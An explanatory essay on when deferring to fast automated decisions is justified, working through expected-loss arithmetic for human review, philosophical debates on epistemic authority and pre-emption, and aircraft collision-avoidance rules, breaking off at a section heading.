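# When is deference to fast automated decisions justified rather than merely convenient?

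## What has to be justified, and how to calculate it

Deferring to an automated decision means acting on or believing a system's output because the system gave it, without settling the matter by one's own judgment. For example, a driver using satellite navigation in an unfamiliar city may have perhaps five seconds to take a right turn shown on the screen. The driver has no map to compare and cannot see the traffic three streets away, so the driver follows the instruction. This nearly always works out well, but The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* recalls that some drivers have followed the route into a river. Whether a driver arrives on time or ends up in a river, the outcome alone does not settle whether the driver was right to defer.

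This example illustrates most of the terms needed for that question. The five seconds are the *decision window*, the time between the system's output and the last moment at which a person could still change the result. The system's *track record* is its measured results on cases like the one at hand, and its *validated domain* is the range of conditions in which that record was established. A road that flooded this morning lies outside the domain, even if the system has a good record on dry roads. A *defeater* is evidence that the output is wrong or that the system cannot be trusted in this case, such as a barrier or brown water across the road. *Automation bias* means following an automated cue, or relying on the absence of one, when accessible evidence contradicts it. A driver who sees the water and follows the route anyway shows automation bias, as does one who carries on because no alert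 has sounded. A driver who takes a bad route in the dark, with nothing to see, was unlucky in the system but does not show automation bias, because no accessible evidence contradicted the route.

Deference in this sense is a behavior, so a person can routinely defer to a system they distrust. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, a state of mind, from reliance, a behavior, and notes that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload.

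### Who made the time short

Decision windows are short for different reasons. Physics sets an *imposed* time limit. When the car ahead brakes hard, the gap closes whether or not the driver behind is looking, and spending more money would not slow it. The speed of rivals sets a *competitive* limit. A trader who studies an offer for a minute finds that a faster trader has taken it. An organisation sets a *chosen* limit when it wants more volume or lower costs. If a licensing office gives its clerks ninety seconds for each application that software has already scored, that limit comes from a staffing decision, and a different staffing decision could raise it to nine minutes.

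The source of the time limit determines which alternatives deference should be compared with. If the limit is imposed, a slow, careful decision is impossible, so the fact that a careful person with an hour to spare would have done better is no objection to deference. If the limit is chosen, a careful decision is possible and belongs in the comparison, even though it has drawbacks. A clerk may have no time to check a decision, for example, even though the office could have allowed time for it. Competitive limits fall between these two cases. One firm cannot slow down without losing business, but a whole market could if an exchange or a regulator required it. Deference may therefore be the best choice open to each firm even though the arrangement as a whole is a poor one.

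### Two questions about evidence and motive

Suppose a large, well-run study has shown that an automated dose checker makes fewer mistakes than pharmacists do. One hospital pharmacy adopts the checker because of the study, while another adopts it to save two salaries and never reads the study. Are both justified in adopting it?

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, distinguish between having good reasons for a belief and holding the belief for those reasons. Silva and Oliveira explain this distinction in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*. Someone who knows that Simon said he would be home, and that Simon is reliable, has good reason to believe that Simon is home, even if the thought never occurs to them. This is *propositional* justification. *Doxastic* justification also requires the person to hold the belief, and to base it on those reasons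 in an appropriate way. Silva and Oliveira use an example from the philosopher John Turri, in which two jurors have heard the same strong evidence against a defendant. One reasons from the evidence to guilt. The other also cites the evidence, but accepts that it points to guilt because of a tea-leaf reading. Both jurors have propositional justification for believing the defendant is guilty, but only the first has doxastic justification.

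Applied to machines, the distinction means asking whether the evidence supports deference in a given case and whether people defer because of that evidence. Both are true at the first pharmacy. At the second, the evidence supports deference, but people don't defer because of it.

How much the second answer matters depends on whether deference is more like believing or more like acting. Silva and Oliveira discuss a rescuer who saves a child in order to harm it years later. Many moral theories permit the rescue despite the vile motive. Philosophers dispute whether beliefs work the same way, but following a dose checker is an act, and what matters to today's patients is whether the dose is right. For now, the second pharmacy's patients are as safe as the first's. A practice can therefore be justified even when its motive is convenience.

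The "for now" matters because motive affects how each pharmacy would respond if the system got worse. Suppose the manufacturer changes the software and errors triple. The first pharmacy now has a reason to stop deferring, because its original reason for doing so has gone. The second pharmacy's reason is unchanged, since it still saves the two salaries. As a working definition, *merely convenient deference* is deference that people keep up because it saves effort, time or blame, and that would continue even after bad news about the system.

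The definition follows an established account of what it is for a belief to rest on a reason. On this account, which Bondy (2017) calls dispositional in *Epistemic basing relation*, a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise it or give it up on losing the reason. Rival accounts are based on what caused the belief, and they can give a different verdict when a practice has two supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* illustrates such cases with a five-legged table that could stand on its four corner legs alone or on its middle leg alone. Similarly, a pharmacy might take the study seriously but also have been willing to keep the checker just for the salaries. On a causal account its practice rests on both, but on the definition used here it is merely convenient, because it would continue for the salaries even if the evidence were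 gone. That classification may seem harsh for a belief, but it seems right for an institution, since the people affected by the practice need to know what will happen when the system gets worse.

Two refinements are needed. First, "bad news" has to mean news that some available alternative would now do better. A lookout in fog may be right, rather than lazy, to keep following a faulty radar, because the alternative is to see nothing. Second, Silva and Oliveira reasonably doubt that people are disposed to adjust their confidence to every small shift in probability, but an organisation can write down in advance the error rate at which it will stop deferring.

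### Comparing the machine with the best alternative

The question about evidence has an answer in numbers, at least in principle. Follow the machine without review when its expected loss is below that of the best alternative available in the time, counting the costs of delay and checking. Expected loss is the probability of each kind of mistake multiplied by what the mistake costs, added up. (How a person who has an opinion of their own should combine it with the machine's verdict, by replacing it or by weighing the two together, is a further question.)

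Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a criterion of this kind for failure detection, such as noticing that an engine is about to fail. It takes the rate of misses and the rate of false alarms for the human and for the automation, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the prior probability that a failure is occurring at all. For either candidate, measuring losses against a correct decision:

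expected loss = P(failure) × miss rate × cost of a miss + P(no failure) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose failures occur on one occasion in 1,000. The machine misses 1% of them and raises a false alarm on 2% of normal occasions, while a person misses 30% and raises a false alarm on 0.1%. The machine catches more failures, but it also raises many more false alarms, because normal occasions are 999 times as common as failures. Relying on the machine therefore does less harm on average only if a miss is more than about 65 times as harmful as a false alarm, which is easily true for an engine fire but not for a jammed printer.

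Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked through a case with an imposed limit. The car ahead brakes hard, and the driver behind does nothing. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. On the assumption that its two judgments fail independently, the chances of preventing the accident are:

- with a warning: P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)
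- with automatic braking: P(computer detects the danger) × P(computer detects that the driver is not braking)

The second product is the first without its last factor, which is never more than one. So automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning does, and more if some drivers ignore the warning or respond too late.

When the road is safe, a mistaken computer is as likely to trigger unnecessary braking as an unnecessary warning. The warning annoys the driver, but the braking may get the car hit from behind. Having the computer wait for better information could reduce these mistakes, but it would leave the driver less time to react to a warning. The argument for letting the computer brake is strongest when the driver has the least time to react, but even then it depends on how often the computer brakes unnecessarily.

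The same authors report simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to accept a system that blocked unsafe lane changes, even though blocking prevented accidents better than warning did. People seem happier to let a machine do what they failed to do than to let it stop them from doing what they want. So whether users welcome a system is a poor guide to whether they should defer to it.

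### When a reviewer helps

Institutions usually have a person approve or change a machine's output, rather than choosing outright between the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this job with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how well people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is a wrong output. The reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of the system's errors that they correct, and their *false override rate* is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes monitoring from intervention. The distinction matters here because an error noticed after the decision window has closed can no longer be corrected, so it doesn't count towards the catch rate.

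Discussions of human oversight tend to dwell on the catch rate and forget the other number. Both belong in the sum. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the catch rate, *f* the false override rate, *L* the loss from one wrong decision, and *K* the cost of checking and delay per decision. Without review the expected loss per decision is *eL*. With review it is *e*(1 − *c*)*L* for the errors that slip through, plus (1 − *e*)*fL* for the good outputs that the reviewer spoils, plus *K*. So review helps when

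*e* × *c* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L* + *K*

Suppose a machine gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong. An unhurried reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 1% of the 980 correct decisions. This removes 12 errors and adds about 10, so the total falls from 20 to roughly 18. If the same reviewer is hurried and catches only 15% of the errors, while still wrongly changing 1% of the correct decisions, the review removes 3 errors and adds about 10, so the total rises from 20 to roughly 27. With these figures, a reviewer has to catch 49% of the errors to break even, not counting the cost of the reviewer's time.

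The result is sensitive to how good the machine is. Here are the wrong decisions left after review if the two reviewers keep the same rates and only the machine's error rate changes:

| Machine errors per 1,000 decisions | Left after unhurried review | Left after hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.8 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 17.8 | 26.8 |
| 100 | 49 | 94 |

If the machine makes 2 errors in 1,000 outputs, even a reviewer who caught both would do more harm than good, because wrongly overturning 1% of the 998 good outputs would add about 10 errors. If it makes 100, even the hurried reviewer removes more errors than they add. The hurried reviewer breaks even at a machine error rate of about 6%, and the unhurried one at about 1.6%. Nobody can tell whether review helps or harms in a given practice without knowing the machine's error rate, *e*.

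The example also rests on the assumption that all wrong decisions are equally harmful, which is often false. If a missed error does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a wrongly changed output, the hurried reviewer's 3 catches outweigh the 10 spoiled outputs. The same hurried check can therefore be worth having on a system that might release a poison but not on one that sorts post.

False overrides happen in practice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who had an algorithm's recommendation when deciding bail, that is, whether a defendant goes free before trial. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the study had to develop methods for comparing the judges with the algorithm. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of them overrode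 no better than at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An average over all the judges would hide the most useful finding, that review by some of them is worthwhile.

A reviewer might be useful if they have access to something the machine lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration (2026)* models people who treat a machine's recommendation as independent of their own information even when both draw on the same evidence, and who therefore count that evidence twice. When the overlap is small, they still decide better with the machine's help. As the machine improves, it eventually does best alone, because double counting still distorts the assisted person's decisions.

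This raises some doubt about a standard that researchers often use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews work in which reliance counts as appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. By that standard, someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system may get excellent results and still be merely complying. This is a fair description of the person's skill, but the standard is too strict for judging the practice, because it would condemn the driver whose car brakes by itself. When there is too little time to tell good outputs from bad, people can only choose between blanket policies, and accepting everything may be the best of them. The European Union's data protection supervisor applies a test closer to the calculation. It counts human oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive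 effect on outcomes (EDPS, 2025), so the hurried reviewer fails the test however conscientious they are.

### What checking costs, and who pays for errors

Convenience legitimately enters the calculation through *K*. The unhurried reviewer above prevents a net 2.2 wrong decisions per 1,000. If a wrong decision costs $500, that is worth $1,100, or $1.10 for each decision reviewed. At a wage of $40 an hour, $1.10 buys about a minute and forty seconds of review. If a proper check takes five minutes, the organisation should skip it, and saving effort is a good reason to defer. If a wrong decision costs $10,000, the same check is worth $22, or 33 minutes of review, and skipping it to save five minutes would be negligent.

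Some checks cannot be made easy. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, separates two kinds of mistake in legal documents that AI tools draft. A lawyer can look up a fabricated citation because it is on the page, but can find a controlling precedent that the tool missed only by redoing the research. Catching most omissions therefore takes about as much work as doing the job without the tool. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that software reviewers who skim are weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, and that making verification easier will change their decision more than better intentions will.

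But whose costs and benefits? Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. Checking takes effort, with diminishing returns. The worker maximises their own payoff, while the employer has a different one. In the paper's illustrative settings the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the machine 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure costs 6; for the employer the figures are 14 and 12. Let doing the task by hand cost the worker 2.5 in effort, of which the employer bears the equivalent of 30%. The payoffs come out as follows:

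| | Task done by hand | Machine's output accepted unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Employer | 6.75 | 4.9 |

The worker gains by handing the task over unchecked, and the employer loses, even though nobody in the model is biased, careless or wrong about the machine. Whether the worker checks depends on how readily their effort turns into detected errors. With these numbers, a worker has to be nearly eight times as good at detection for checking to benefit the worker as for it to benefit the employer. Workers between those two levels rationally don't check, although the employer would want them to. Because each payoff is linear in the share of tasks delegated, the best choice is normally to delegate everything or nothing, and a tiny difference in ability can switch a worker between the two. The model leaves out false overrides, which makes checking look somewhat better than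 it is, but the gap between private and shared interest does not depend on that omission.

The gap widens when errors harm outsiders. An organisation that bears only a tenth of the loss from a wrong decision will value the $1.10 check at 11 cents, so almost no check will seem worth making. Its arithmetic may be correct, but it has used the wrong *L* by counting only its own share of the loss.

An unmeasured *e* does similar damage, because people who don't know the error rate tend to act as if it were small. This happens even in law, where professional duties are strict. Williams cites studies in which general-purpose language models answered 58% to 82% of case-law queries incorrectly, and commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17% to 33%. These studies used differing methods, and they did not grade how serious the errors were or measure how easily a lawyer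 would notice them, so *L* and *c* remain unknown. The American Bar Association's guidance allows lawyers to verify less when prior testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. That is the right rule, but most tools have not had that testing. The New York courts' rules, which Williams examines in detail, instead require careful human review, but give no figure for how many errors such review catches.

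Blame can also distort the calculation. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that judges expect less blame when a released defendant goes on to offend if they can cite a lenient recommendation. It does not show that the decisions got worse, because a judge who had been detaining people for fear of bad publicity may have made better decisions once the algorithm offered some protection from blame. But an inaccurate algorithm could offer the same protection, so a judge's willingness to follow a recommendation is weak evidence that the recommendation is good.

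## Should a machine's verdict replace one's own reasons or be weighed with them?

Comparing expected losses settles whether a practice should include a human check, but not what a person who already has an opinion should do with the machine's verdict. Suppose a pharmacist thinks a dose is too high and then sees that the dose checker has approved it. On the *pre-emption* view, an authority's verdict should replace one's own reasons, so the pharmacist should set the doubt aside. On the *total evidence view*, the pharmacist should weigh the verdict together with the reasons for the doubt. Both views grew out of arguments about human authorities, and several parts of those arguments change when the authority is a machine.

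### The case for replacement

Pre-emption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about political authority. An authority passes Raz's test, which Keren quotes in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, if people are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, a hiker wants to get down a mountain before dark and avoid loose snow. A guide passes the test if the hiker does better at both by obeying the guide. The guide has already taken the dark and the snow into account, so a hiker who weighs the guide's instruction against the snow counts the snow twice.

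Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, extends the account from action to belief. If someone conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working the matter out themselves, they should let the authority's belief replace their other reasons. They still have those reasons but no longer base their belief on them. Zagzebski's main interest is religious authority, but she remarks that even a GPS can be authoritative, since the test does not require anyone to have issued an instruction.

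The main argument for pre-emption concerns track records. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, traces it to Raz, who held that on endorsing an authority's judgment "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". Step by step, it runs:

1. The authority is right more often than you are on questions of this kind.
2. If you always adopt its verdict, you will be right exactly as often as it is.
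3. If you let your own reasons count, you will sometimes depart from its verdict.
4. Because it is right more often than you are, these departures will lose more correct answers than they gain.
5. So you reach its level of accuracy only by letting its verdict replace your reasons entirely.

Suppose a driver often chooses between two routes. The navigation system picks the faster one on 900 of 1,000 trips, and the driver, using the same traffic map, picks it on 700. Suppose also that the driver's opinion adds nothing to the system's, so the system is right 90% of the time whether or not the driver agrees. They then disagree on 250 trips, and the system is right on 225 of those. A driver who overrides it on a fifth of the disagreements loses 45 correct choices and gains 5, which leaves 860. Overriding on half of them leaves 800, and overriding on all of them leaves 700, the driver's own score.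 Overriding the system more often therefore lowers accuracy, as the argument implies.

Now suppose that on 40 of the 1,000 trips, the driver has read a notice that a street on the recommended route will be closed, and the system has no data on the closure. The notice is accurate on 36 of those trips and out of date on 4. The system is still right on 900 trips overall. A driver who follows it on every trip except those 40 gets 932 right, despite being a much worse judge of routes in general. Step 4 fails because it treats departures as a random sample of disagreements, whereas this driver departs only on trips where the system is usually wrong.

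One compromise, which Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* attributes to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, is to follow the authority except when one is sure that it is wrong. Hexsel endorses the reply that laypeople are often certain of falsehoods, sometimes because they know so little. Suppose the driver also has a strong hunch on 40 other trips, with no information behind it, and the system is right on about 37 of them.

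| Driver's policy | Faster route taken, per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|
| Always follow the system | 900 |
| Follow except on the 40 trips with a notice | 932 |
| Follow except when there is a notice or a strong hunch | 898 |

The hunches cancel all the gains from the notices, so the track-record argument is good advice only for a driver who cannot tell a notice from a hunch.

Keren objects that belief allows a third option. In an example from Raz, a shareholder can only sell or not sell, but someone who disagrees with an expert can suspend judgment and so avoid the worst outcome, a false belief. Zagzebski replies that the expert can suspend judgment too, and that one does best by following the expert in that as well. Time pressure strengthens Zagzebski's position because it can make suspending judgment useless. A driver five seconds from a turn, for example, chooses a route even by driving straight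 on. But a bank that doubts a fraud score can sometimes hold the payment for an hour, which gives it the third option Keren describes.

Keren also defends pre-emption by arguing that people who recheck all the evidence as a precaution do not trust the expert, just as parents who install cameras around the house as a precaution do not trust the babysitter. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, so one can take fewer precautions without giving them all up. Even without this reply, the argument is much weaker for machines, because checking a dose checker does not wrong it, and the only objection to checking is the time and effort it takes.

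### What the best version of pre-emption allows

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends the view more carefully. An expert has very probably considered whatever a layperson knows about the question, and has weighed it with more skill. A layperson who adds that evidence again will end up at least slightly away from the expert's judgment, which the layperson has good reason to regard as the best reading of the evidence. Grundmann compares the layperson's reasons to the look of widgets under a red lamp. Someone who learns about the lamp should stop treating the red look, however vivid, as evidence that the widgets are red.

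The argument holds only if the layperson has no reason to think the expert lacks some of the layperson's evidence, the expert is judging within their own field, and the evidence does not allow several equally rational answers. Grundmann would therefore let the driver act on the closure notice.

People can check more easily what evidence a machine has left out than what a human expert has. Nobody can list everything a consultant has noticed about a patient, but a hospital can list the inputs of its dose checker. If those inputs include kidney function, and the checker has a good record on patients with kidney disease, a pharmacist worried about the kidneys should drop the worry. But a pharmacist who has just heard that the patient vomited up the last dose should still take that into account, because the checker doesn't have that information.

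The argument for pre-emption also fits machines poorly because their users are often not laypeople. Hexsel defends pre-emption only for people who know little about a field and face experts who know a great deal. Jäger notes that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally count as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. The argument may therefore apply to a patient reading a scan result at home but only weakly to the radiologist.

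Defenders of pre-emption also disagree about absurd verdicts. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills a day, Zagzebski thinks the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Grundmann objects that once the doctor's verdict has replaced the patient's medical reasons, those reasons can no longer count against it, so the patient needs grounds from outside medicine, such as the physical impossibility of swallowing so many pills. Grundmann's requirement seems too strict for machines. A misplaced decimal point in the data can produce an absurd dose, and its absurdity may be the only sign of the error that a pharmacist can see in time.

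### The case for weighing everything

Authorities miss things. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot had carefully calculated a route that passed one point at 9,500 feet. His flight instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called the plan nonsense, prescribed 5,500 feet and a different route, and got into the plane without explaining. Bocheński obeyed. His calculations may have been sound, and nothing in the story indicates that the instructor knew of them.

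Even when the track-record argument shows that one should accept the authority's answer, one's own reasons can affect how confident one should be in it. Jäger presents an argument of this kind by the philosopher Katherine Dormandy. To illustrate, suppose a machine's verdict makes an answer 90% likely, or 9 to 1. The user has a separate clue that is twice as likely to turn up if the answer is right as if it is wrong, whatever the machine's output. The odds become 18 to 1, or about 95%. A clue of the same strength against the answer would lower them to 9 to 2, or about 82%. The machine's answer is still the better bet in both cases, so a driver choosing a route would follow it. But for a nurse about to give a drug, an 18% chance of error might justify a phone call to check when a 5% chance would not.

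Defenders of pre-emption reply that the authority has usually taken the clue into account already, so using it again counts it twice. Jäger answers that "the authority believes this partly because of the clue" is a different reason from the clue itself, and that a person may add the two together. But being different reasons does not make them independent evidence. If a machine reports a probability of 90% that already reflects the clue correctly, the clue should not change the user's estimate. Jäger's answer works better for a machine that reports only "yes" or "no", because the clue can still help the user judge whether the verdict was a close call.

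Dormandy (2017) adds in *Epistemic Authority* that people who have good reasons for a belief but do not use them lose doxastic justification for it. As with the two pharmacies, this loss matters less for an act, such as following a dose checker, than for a belief.

Lackey's objection, as Jäger reports it, concerns people who have chosen their authorities badly. Someone who grew up among extremists will sincerely believe that the group's leaders are the best guide to the truth, and pre-emption then removes the reasons that might have led them out. Jäger points out that the objection fails if an authority must actually be better placed, not merely seem so. This reply saves the definition of authority but doesn't help the person inside the group. An office that bought a poor system because of its reputation has the same problem.

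### Lange's rule for AI systems

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that AI makes such problems worse. Human experts who are out of their depth may hesitate or contradict themselves, while an opaque system can return a wrong answer in the same form as a right one. Its general success also encourages users to assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. Lange therefore proposes a version of the total evidence view in which users withhold or revisit deference if any of these conditions holds:

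- **Domain mismatch:** the question lies outside the system's validated domain.
- **Signs of unreliability:** evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors.
- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers.

This rule is closer to pre-emption than Lange's description suggests. Pre-emption also applies only within the authority's domain. Zagzebski allows people to withdraw their trust, Grundmann exempts evidence that the expert has not considered, and Jäger credits Grundmann with accepting disagreement among authorities as a ground for rejecting an outrageous claim. Lange defines the system's output as one reason for the user to integrate with others, but when none of the four conditions holds, the rule requires no integration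 and the user does exactly what a defender of pre-emption would do. A mild doubt based on nothing new would slightly lower the user's confidence on a strict total evidence view, but it has no effect under Lange's rule.

The difference is that Lange's rule requires users to keep watching for the four conditions the rest of the time, which Lange expects to preserve their expertise. Lange offers no measurements to support this prediction about behavior. A hurried reviewer could adopt the rule, never check for the conditions, and defer every time.

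The condition about novel evidence also needs a threshold. Users of an opaque system can almost always suppose that it overlooked something. If a vague suspicion is enough, the rule allows the driver's hunches as well as the notices, and accuracy falls from 932 to 898.

Neither view settles every disagreement. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small clot in the lung, a history of gastrointestinal bleeding and chronic kidney disease. A hypothetical system that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor would rather monitor the patient, who is stable and is worried about the drugs after bad experiences with them. Under Lange's rule, the doctor should withhold deference because the system may not have considered the patient's account. Pre-emption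 gives no reason to defer either, since the system is no better than the doctor and clinical guidelines allow more than one reasonable treatment. But neither view determines which treatment the doctor should choose. Pozzi and colleagues add that the doctor must be able to give the patient reasons for the choice, and the system's good record does not provide them.

### Is reliability enough?

*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) disputes an assumption that both sides have shared so far, that a sufficiently accurate system can be an authority. It draws on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities, and argues that expertise requires understanding and abilities that AI systems lack. On this account, a person who successfully makes such a system part of their own thinking can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and others may have an obligation to rely on the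 hybrid but not on the system alone.

Reliabilists judge a source by how often it is right. Lange cites Durán and Jongsma's argument that trust in medical AI depends on the reliability of its outputs and does not necessarily require transparency. Lange also allows that a system can be an authority without having beliefs or intending to inform anyone. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) suggests avoiding the dispute over words by treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers when deciding whether to rely on them, while granting that they probably have no mental states.

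The reliabilists seem to be right about decisions well inside the validated domain. If a pharmacist and a dose checker make the same errors at the same rate, the pharmacist's understanding of pharmacology does not make the patient safer. Understanding matters at the edge of the domain. A pharmacist who knows why a drug harms the kidneys may notice that a patient is unlike anyone in the checker's trials, which an average error rate cannot reveal. The expertise objection is therefore a good argument for having someone with understanding decide where to use the system, but a weaker one for having that person reconsider each output.

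### Autonomy and the duty to judge

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) raise ethical objections to what they call strong automation bias, in which operators follow a system's output even though they have attended to evidence against it. In their example, a system classifies a lung nodule as benign. A radiologist sees irregular, spiky edges, knows the patient has a significant smoking history and judges that the nodule is probably not benign. The radiologist still discharges the patient, believing the system is the better authority.

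They argue that this action conflicts with the radiologist's own belief and so is not self-governed. They accept that this argument fails for an unsure radiologist who, on reflection, trusts the system more. For that case, they argue that autonomy includes the capacity to revise one's beliefs, and that people whose trust never falls, however many errors accumulate, are not properly exercising that capacity. They do not say how many errors are too many. Their last argument about autonomy is that staff may stop seeing themselves as entitled to judge at all if they must write a long justification at work whenever they depart from the system, and lose practice in judging for themselves.

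Zagzebski would reply that a self-governing person can decide to rely on a better judge, and that belief on authority follows from autonomy. This is a good defense of the reflective radiologist, but it doesn't apply to staff whose employer decided for them. The argument about workplaces therefore seems the hardest to answer.

Jovchevski and colleagues also argue that deference can breach a duty to judge. When lives are at stake, the human in the process is there to consider the particular case and answer for the decision with reasons that bear on it. It is not enough that the system has generally been reliable. They find an error made through such deference morally more troubling than the same error made by a system with full authority to decide.

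The duty can harm the people it is meant to respect. Suppose the radiologist's doubts rest only on features that the system has already used, and that the system is right in 90% of such disagreements. A radiologist who always acts on these doubts will then make nine wrong decisions for every system error they correct. Many patients would presumably prefer a decision that is more likely to be right over one that the radiologist can explain better.

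Jovchevski and colleagues concede that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks that people cannot verify, or could verify only in an unreasonably long time. Human intervention might then even be undesirable. Many fast decisions meet the condition about time, but the system must also have a good record, so the concession does not cover a hurried operator using an unproven system. Where it does apply, the human's role is doubtful, because an operator with no time to judge cannot fulfil a duty to judge, and the operator's presence is not evidence that anyone has considered the case.

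### Weighing in advance

The total evidence view, taken literally, requires a person to recall their reasons, estimate how strong each is and combine them with the machine's verdict. Lange's rule is quicker but still involves four checks. A driver five seconds from a turn can do very little of this, so the driver has to do any weighing beforehand and turn it into a rule about when to follow the machine.

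Raz's theory allows for rules of deference. Raz calls a reason not to act on certain other reasons an *exclusionary reason*. Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* says Raz hoped to use this idea to explain, among other things, deference to expert advice and the way people bind themselves by making a decision. Adopting a rule of deference involves both, as when someone decides on Monday to follow the machine on Friday. *Epistemic Authority*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that Zagzebski allows even a strategy to serve as an authority, so the rule could replace the driver's judgment at the turn.

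Pre-emption is then a fair description of what the driver does at the turn, but it offers little help in writing the rule. Whoever writes the rule must choose the system, the conditions for using it and the exceptions. Those choices should draw on all the available evidence, so the total evidence view is the better guide to them. The drawback of following a rule set in advance is that the driver cannot act on a good reason that nobody foresaw.

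An organisation can apply most of Lange's conditions before the decision window opens. It can switch a system off outside its validated domain and check past records for recurring errors. It can also settle conflicts between authorities by ranking them, as aviation does by telling pilots to follow the collision-avoidance system over an air traffic controller. Novel evidence is harder to plan for because it often appears only at the last moment. Telling a driver to follow the route "unless you have evidence that the system did not consider" is useless when the driver has five seconds to decide. The instruction is usable if it names exceptions the driver can recognise at a glance, such as a barrier or water on the road.

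An exception is justified only if it gains more correct choices than it loses. Suppose the driver has no advance notice of the 40 closures and must spot them from roadside signs within five seconds. The driver spots 20, and overriding on those trips gains 18 correct choices and loses 2. If the driver also mistakes some other sign for a closure on 20 ordinary trips, that loses a net of about 17 correct choices, and the total number correct drops to 899. With these figures, the exception is worth having only if such mistakes stay below about 18 per 1,000 trips. A rule with no exceptions can therefore be best even when everyone knows it gives the wrong answer in some cases.

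A rule also changes who can answer the objections about autonomy and judgment. Drivers who adopt a rule on good evidence govern themselves by it, but employees who must follow their employer's rule do not, unless they helped make it or can challenge it. The duty to judge passes to the rule's author, who can give reasons for treating a whole class of cases in a certain way but has never seen the particular case. Anyone who believes that a person facing grave harm has a right to individual judgment will reject a general rule as a substitute, and should conclude that such decisions need more time or should not go to a machine at all. Jovchevski and colleagues leave open how many errors should end deference. For those who accept the substitute, the rule's author has to set that number, because the operator has no time to count errors when the decision comes.

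## Aircraft collision avoidance: following the machine by rule

Airline pilots already follow a machine's commands under a rule set in advance. If the cockpit collision-avoidance system issues a climb command, they must climb, even if an air traffic controller has just told them to descend. The aircraft's speed limits the time to decide, since two jets on crossing paths can close at more than 700 knots. Regulators made the rule clear only after a collision that killed 71 people, and radar data suggest that many pilots still don't follow it properly.

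### How the system works

The system is called TCAS, for Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau, describes how it works:

1. **Interrogation.** TCAS transmits a radio signal to which the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing.
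2. **Prediction.** Once a second, TCAS recalculates how long it will be until each aircraft is at its closest, and whether the vertical gap will then be too small.
3. **Warning.** Above 20,000 feet, when a threatening aircraft is less than 48 seconds away, a voice calls "traffic, traffic". The crew looks for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre yet.
4. **Order.** At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb", and displays the vertical speed required. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

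The time to closest approach is roughly the distance divided by the closing speed. In the collision the BFU investigated, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart when the orders came and were closing at about 710 knots. That gives 36 seconds, exactly the time they took to collide.

TCAS does not depend on ground equipment, so a controller's mistake cannot make its advisories wrong. But it also does not take into account the controller's instructions or the pilot's intentions, according to IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022). It cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder, according to the aviation safety reference article *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*.

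### Why one crew can defeat both orders

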